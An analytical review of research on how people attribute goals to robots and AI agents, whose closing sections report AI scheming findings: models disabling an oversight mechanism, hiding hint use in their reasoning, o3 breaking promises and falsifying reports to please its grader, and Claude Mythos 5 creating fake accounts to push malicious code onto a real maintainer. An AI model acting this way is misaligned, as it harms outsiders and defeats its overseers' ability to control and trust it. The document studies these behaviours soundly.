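After each set of four questions, people rated their overall confidence at 3.48 out of 5 for the video, 3.25 for the sentence, 2.98 for the saliency map and 2.94 for the reward forecast. Their low confidence in the saliency map was appropriate, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. But they were also less confident with the forecast than with the sentence, even though they did better with the forecast. They found the forecast the hardest to use, so their confidence may have depended more on how easy an explanation was to read than on how much it revealed.

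Looking back, people also seemed less sure that they had done well than they had been of each answer. Their ratings for individual answers averaged 3.7 for the video and 3.5 for the sentence, about a quarter of a point higher than their overall ratings. The difference was slightly larger for the other two explanations.

### No way to answer "it could be either"

Participants had to pick one goal, so they could express doubt only through the confidence scale. When Hilpert and colleagues let people answer in their own words, some said that a learning robot did not seem to have a goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) used a compromise in which 100 participants watched an agent looking for a gem and ticked every gem they thought was likely to be its goal. If the right gem was among them, they earned 5 cents divided by the number of gems ticked.

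Under that rule, someone who thinks two gems are equally likely can expect 2.5 cents whether they tick one or both, so they lose no money by showing their doubt. Someone who leans 60 to 40 towards one gem can expect 3 cents from ticking only that gem and 2.5 from ticking both, so they do slightly better by hiding their doubt.

Towers and colleagues also noticed that the *Ms. Pacman* agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals. An agent that is trying to survive but runs into a ghost looks as if it is trying to die. Several participants said that the task or the explanations had confused them. Participants had to answer comprehension questions, but the survey had no later attention checks.

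Except in the video condition, people judged the agents from explanations instead of watching them play. People can do much better when they simply watch. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched animated figures in 100 videos and named their goals correctly 78 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but people's poor scores with saliency maps do not show that they are generally poor at recognising goals.

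Towers and colleagues did not set out to vary whether the evidence was enough to identify the agent's goal, which is the study's main weakness as evidence about underdetermined goals. The video revealed more than the sentence, but it was also a different medium, lasted longer and showed several moves, and any of these differences could have affected confidence.

### What two earlier experiments found

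Towers and colleagues write that observers in two earlier experiments also performed poorly despite high confidence. Those experiments, which both used agents trained on different rewards, only partly support this claim.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge which of two rewards an agent cared about more, or whether it was indifferent, and then to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They analysed answers from 127 people about agents driving on a motorway and from 159 people about *Ms. Pacman* agents. Towers and colleagues incorrectly describe the task as choosing the better of two agents.

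Some participants saw videos of an agent, and the rest saw still images with bars that broke down the agent's expected future reward. People who saw the bars were significantly more accurate in both experiments but not correspondingly more confident. Average confidence was above the midpoint of the scale in every condition, including those where people were least accurate. This supports the claim that confidence does not follow accuracy, although confidence above the midpoint is not necessarily high.

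One driving agent's goal was nearly underdetermined by its behaviour. It earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. A fast driver has to change lanes to overtake, so someone watching the car weave through traffic may not be able to tell which reward is larger. People who watched randomly chosen videos correctly put speed first 18 per cent of the time, and those who watched videos of important moments did so 26 per cent of the time. Guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent. With the reward bars, the figures were 44 and 55 per cent. The published confidence ratings are averages over many questions, so they do not show how sure people were about this one.

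*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) measured participants' satisfaction, not their confidence. The researchers trained three *Ms. Pacman* agents, one to focus on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on avoiding ghosts. For each agent, 81 people saw pictures of five moments from the game, with the agent's moves, and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Some also saw an altered version of each picture, with a small change meant to make the agent move differently.

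The altered pictures can help to show why an agent does not take the shortest route to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the route. If it would take the route once the ghost was gone, it was probably avoiding the ghost. The pictures were meant to change the *Ms. Pacman* agents' moves, but did so in only 46 to 59 per cent of cases.

People who saw no altered pictures scored an average of 0.8 out of 3, compared with 1.18 for those who saw pictures made by an older method and 1.65 for those who saw pictures made by the new one. Yet the people who saw no altered pictures were the most satisfied, averaging 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the older method. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered pictures, so the satisfaction ratings may partly reflect the pictures' quality.

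The scoring was strict. A participant who chose both power pills and blue ghosts for the agent that focused on blue ghosts got no point, although the agent has to eat a power pill before it can eat a ghost. Some of the answers that got no point therefore confused a means with an end, or sensibly mentioned both.

Understanding what an agent focused on also did not help people predict how well it would do. According to Huber and colleagues, people often assume an agent will score more points if it survives longer. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one that focused on blue ghosts, but scored less than half as many points.

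### Are people less sure about robots than about humans?

An experiment in which a person or a robot burned a cake is sometimes cited as evidence that people are less confident about a robot's intentions than a human's. The original paper, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), draws that conclusion, but its 90 participants never rated their confidence. The researchers inferred it from how closely participants agreed with each other.

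When participants rated how intentional the eight actions were, their agreement was 0.99 for the human and 0.97 for the robot, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated how much control the actor had, it was 0.97 for the human and 0.88 for the robot. Agreement was lower for the robot on all ten questions, though most of the differences were small. These scores describe averages over more than 40 people, so they would be high even if individuals often disagreed.

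Agreement among observers is also a poor measure of their confidence. They can all agree that an action was probably intentional while each has doubts, or split evenly while each is certain. The polarised answers to the InStance questionnaire show that people can hold strong and conflicting views about a robot.

### Changing how much the evidence reveals

A direct test would be to show people the same trained agent in situations where its behavior can show what its goal is and in situations where it can't, and ask how sure they are of the goal each time. No published experiment seems to do this, but several recent ones come close.

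Some studies suggest that people are sensitive to how much they can learn from watching. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, asked 60 people to infer goals and actions in block-building tasks. Their judgments closely followed a model that gives each possible goal a probability based on how much effort different plans would take. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), people could watch other agents to learn where something was. When one agent's path was going to be more informative, they mostly watched that agent. These people had a roughly correct model of the agents' aims, which observers of a newly trained agent may lack.

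Other experiments have varied the evidence people see and measured whether they identify the goal correctly. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), a robot described the steps of its plan, and people guessed its goal much sooner when it began with the most informative steps. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), people chose which of four objectives a language model's training had encouraged. They were right 39.9 per cent of the time after seeing examples selected to illustrate the objective, but only 25.5 per cent of the time after seeing random examples, which is about what guessing would produce. Confidence ratings from people who saw the random examples could have shown whether their confidence was unjustified.

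Research on "legible" robot motion examines both the goals people infer and how confident they are. A motion is legible if people can infer its goal before it is finished. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two side-by-side cups. If it moves straight ahead, its target is unclear until the last moment, but if it swings out to the right early on, it is probably reaching for the right-hand cup. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes the experiment by Dragan and colleagues that founded this research. People watched the first part of a reaching motion, predicted the goal and rated their confidence. The researchers counted a motion as more legible if it led to earlier and more confident correct predictions. This measure is sensible for comparing motions, but it does not show how confident people were when they were wrong.

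*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a planned study that would compare confidence with accuracy more directly, though for beliefs rather than goals. People will talk to a chat partner, infer its beliefs and rate their confidence, and the researchers will check the answers against the positions the partner stated.

The closest completed experiment is about predicting a robot's next action. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot near pedestrians. The robot gave either no signal or some combination of body movements, lights, speech and text. People predicted which of six actions it would take next, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

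| Signal | Predictions right (%) | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4.7 |
| Body movement | 44 | 4.2 |
| Speech | 82 | above 5.5 |
| Written text | 88 | above 5.5 |

Without a signal from the robot, people did no better than chance at choosing among the six options, yet their average confidence was above the midpoint of 4. The robot's body movements tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people found the movements informative but did not always see them as reliable. The movements may also have made people aware that the robot could do several things. Without a signal, people may have expected the robot to carry on as before, and felt confident because they had not thought of any other possibility.

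## Testing whether an attributed purpose is real

The claim that Braitenberg's vehicle is attacking the lamp can be tested by turning the lamp off, and it fails that test. Many attributions are never tested this way, because observers become more certain each time a machine does what they expected and don't look for a situation that could prove them wrong.

### How to prove an attribution wrong

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner keeps turning back at the kitchen door, where there is a dark mat. Its owner thinks it is avoiding the kitchen, but the sensor that stops it from falling down stairs may be registering the mat as a drop.

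The owner can move the mat to the bedroom door. If the cleaner then enters the kitchen and turns back at the bedroom, it was not avoiding the kitchen. The owner should write down this prediction before moving the mat, because afterwards it would be easy to decide that the cleaner has started avoiding the bedroom instead. If the cleaner still turns back at the kitchen, the mat is not the reason, but a raised door sill might be. As with the moved coin, the test can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of.

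To test the owner's judgment, we could show the owner equal numbers of videos of cleaners programmed to avoid a room and cleaners that turn at random, without saying which is which. Suppose the owner sees avoidance in 70 per cent of the avoidance videos and 60 per cent of the random ones. A verdict of "avoiding" is then right only 54 per cent of the time. If the first figure stays at 70 per cent but the owner sees avoidance in just 10 per cent of the random videos, the verdict is right 88 per cent of the time.

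Andersen and colleagues used an extreme version of this control in a virtual-reality experiment, which Reinecke and colleagues also describe. People looked for other beings in a forest that contained none, so every sighting was a mistake. Such a control shows how often people see an agent when there is none, but not whether they are wrong in a particular case.

Before rating their confidence, observers can also list other goals that would fit what they have seen. Someone watching the coin game might then think of "go right" and become less sure that the agent wants the coin. But a long list is not in itself a reason for doubt, because it can include implausible explanations, such as the vacuum cleaner being afraid of the fridge. An experiment on listing alternatives should therefore include agents with clear goals as well as agents with ambiguous ones. The method is useful if it lowers people's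 confidence only for the ambiguous agents.

### Agent or device

The owner could also predict the cleaner's behaviour in two ways, from a goal and from a fixed response such as "turn back at anything dark", and compare the predictions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation.

They used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their "device" model predicts each move from what is directly in front of the triangle and the move it made last. Their "agent" model assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually, but not always, picks a best move for getting there. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

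P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

In one example, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The agent model gives that exact series of moves a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the device model about 1 in 77 million. Both probabilities are tiny because the triangle could have moved in many other ways, but the first is about 940 times the second, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent.

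The device model does better when the triangle repeats itself. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the model assigns each of the four possible moves a 25 per cent chance. If the triangle goes left, the chance of left rises to 40 per cent the next time it is in that situation, then to 50 and 57 per cent if it keeps going left. A triangle that runs in circles keeps returning to the same few situations, so the device model soon predicts it well.

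| How the triangle moves | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | More than 99.9% |
| In circles for 25 steps | Practically 0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 8% |

Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle turn whenever it met a wall. They remark that an observer might say it "wants to avoid walls", but the device model explained its path better.

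The result depends on which models we compare. In another example, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then changes course for the green one. The agent description fits much better than the device description if its model allows for a change of goal, and worse if it does not. For the random moves, the calculation favours "device" by 92 per cent to 8, yet both models predict the moves slightly worse than giving every move a 25 per cent chance. A description can score highly just because the other one is worse. This is the objection that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* later raised against measures of goal-directedness in general.

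A system can also count as an agent here without planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. A complete description of its responses would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

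### Telling users how a system works

There is little evidence that explaining a machine to people stops them from over-attributing intentions and purposes to it. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested the effect of showing people that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Its answers vary because it chooses its words partly at random, but a chat window usually shows only one answer. The researchers expected people who saw the variation to find the model less humanlike.

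Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question, such as a riddle about siblings or whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. They saw a single answer from GPT-4 and, before or after that, two sets of ten answers, one with the similarities highlighted. Each time, they rated how humanlike the model was and how much they trusted it. The number of answers had no significant effect on either rating.

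The interviews suggest that this is because people may see signs of a mind in both varied and consistent answers. One person who saw contradictory answers to the riddle called them "word salad", but another gave the model the top mark for being lifelike because the answers were so different. A third pointed out that a human asked the same thing ten times would also vary the answer. When the ten answers agreed, one person took this to mean that the model was "very confident".

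With 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of them also studied computing, and they already had little tendency to anthropomorphise, which left less room for improvement.

Reinecke and colleagues propose a more thorough lesson. A teacher would explain how chatbots work and why people see minds in them, then show students an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* and point out that it describes a scene that isn't in the play. Similar "inoculation" has made people more resistant to misinformation on other subjects, but Reinecke and colleagues have not tested it with chatbots. The lesson is mainly meant to stop students from trusting false content, and they could learn not to trust it while still thinking that the chatbot wants to help them.

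The kind of information people have about a robot or agent probably affects whether they can identify its goal. Hearing that a robot follows a program does not help, because a robot with any goal could be following a program. The people who noticed that a game-playing agent predicted too many penalties had seen information specific to that agent, a breakdown of the rewards it predicted.

### Scheming and ape language

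The same problems arise in a dispute about whether AI models scheme, that is, whether they are "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

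The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. A single anecdote cannot show which explanation is right. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, reviewed the videos systematically, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

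Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, does not clearly define what would count as scheming, and uses words like "intention" without justification.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal, told them to achieve it "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to pursue the goal. This could be scheming, but the models were also following an unusually forceful instruction. A control run without that instruction would help to separate the two explanations.

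A model's written reasoning does not settle whether a purpose attributed to it is real. In one study, researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. Some researchers have interpreted such omissions as attempts to deceive, but the written reasoning may just be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

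A good reply to these criticisms is that a single violation disproves a developer's claim that a model always respects its limits, even without a control group. A control becomes necessary when someone tries to explain why the model broke them.

In Terrace's more mundane explanation, Nim still had a goal, which was to get the orange. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's signing to "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds an unintended way to get a high score. A model that does this may have no secret plan, but its developers still need to know what it is pursuing. Rejecting the most elaborate explanation of a model's behaviour therefore doesn't show that it has no aims.

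Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously. They point out that training can produce goals nobody intended, that models learn from text full of human deception, and that AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals without being told to.

Wrongly dismissing a real aim could also do much more harm than wrongly believing that an ape can form sentences. If a company decides that a model's attempts to get round its restrictions are only imitation, it may leave the model running, and the attempts will do the same damage whether or not they are imitation. But the company can sensibly restrict the model without exaggerating the risk, even if it thinks the attempts are probably only imitation.

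AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace because they can copy a model, change one thing and run it again from the same point hundreds of times. Two investigations published in 2026 did this.

### Opposite beliefs about a grader

Many language models go through reinforcement learning in which an automated grader scores their work. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, these are as hard to tell apart as an agent that seeks the coin and one that moves to the right.

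In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. A model might recognise new information in a prompt as a test, so the researchers instead trained copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. These documents described what the grader and other parties wanted, but not how AI models responded, so that a model could not imitate an example.

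If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, the researchers changed only one belief in models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and this failed to identify the party. They therefore gave one copy of each model two conflicting beliefs, and gave another copy the same beliefs the other way round.

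In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader wanted the task completed and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while another had learned the reverse. The table shows what we would expect from models with different aims, followed by how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

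| Model | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow the grader | Breaks promise more | Breaks promise less |
| Would follow the leadership | Breaks promise less | Breaks promise more |
| Would follow neither | Same rate | Same rate |
| o3, early in training | 40% | 24% |
| o3, late in training | 87% | 9% |

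The late version followed the grader, and its copies differed by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, produced the same pattern. In tests of coding style, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its preferences between other parties changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models whose preferences they knew, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had not learned its preference well. The error is still a concern because it is in the same direction as their main result. However, it does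 not easily explain why the late version of o3 followed the grader so much more than the early one, since the method was the same for both.

The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that the late version's choices depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It does not establish whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Both versions came from a training run without safety training, and most tests involved writing code. On some coding tasks, the increase during training was small or uncertain.

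### Replaying an incident with different facts

In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Its task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

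The model's written reasoning wrongly described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise. If the model attacked because of this mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. But the model might have attacked regardless of what it believed about the maintainer.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started from the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue 25 times with each of nine amounts of added information. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

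With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing.) So a mistake about the maintainer cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack. The model continued anyway in 3 of 25 runs, which they find concerning. But the other 22 runs count against the idea that the model was determined to harm the maintainer. An explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than information about who would be harmed did.

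A tendency to continue whatever plan was in the summary does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour either. When the researchers had other models continue from the same point, one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The researchers also built 100 new scenarios in which the summary described failed attempts at the task instead of an attack in progress. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of those runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 per cent or less for six other models.

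When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that were not evidence either way. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though human programmers commonly have such files. In other answers, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. The model over-attributed purpose by mistaking an ordinary hobby project for something the test's designers had planted.

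All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. The pattern suggests a motive, but the maintainer was real, so a merely careless reasoner might also have made most of its mistakes in that direction. A further test could make the attack useless for completing the task. If the model then concluded less often that the maintainer was simulated, the case for a motive would be much stronger.

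Newer Anthropic models did much better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. They may have learned to respect limits, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended). Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that had learned to respect limits and one that had learned to behave well when tested would act the same way in any scenario they recognised as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

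More scenarios of the same kind would not resolve this. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help when a model's awareness of being tested interferes with the evaluation. For example, researchers could train one copy of Opus 5.5 on documents indicating that evaluators check for attacks on outsiders, and another on documents indicating that they check only whether the model completes the task. If the second copy attacked more often, Opus 5.5's good behaviour would have depended at least partly on what it thought the evaluators wanted.
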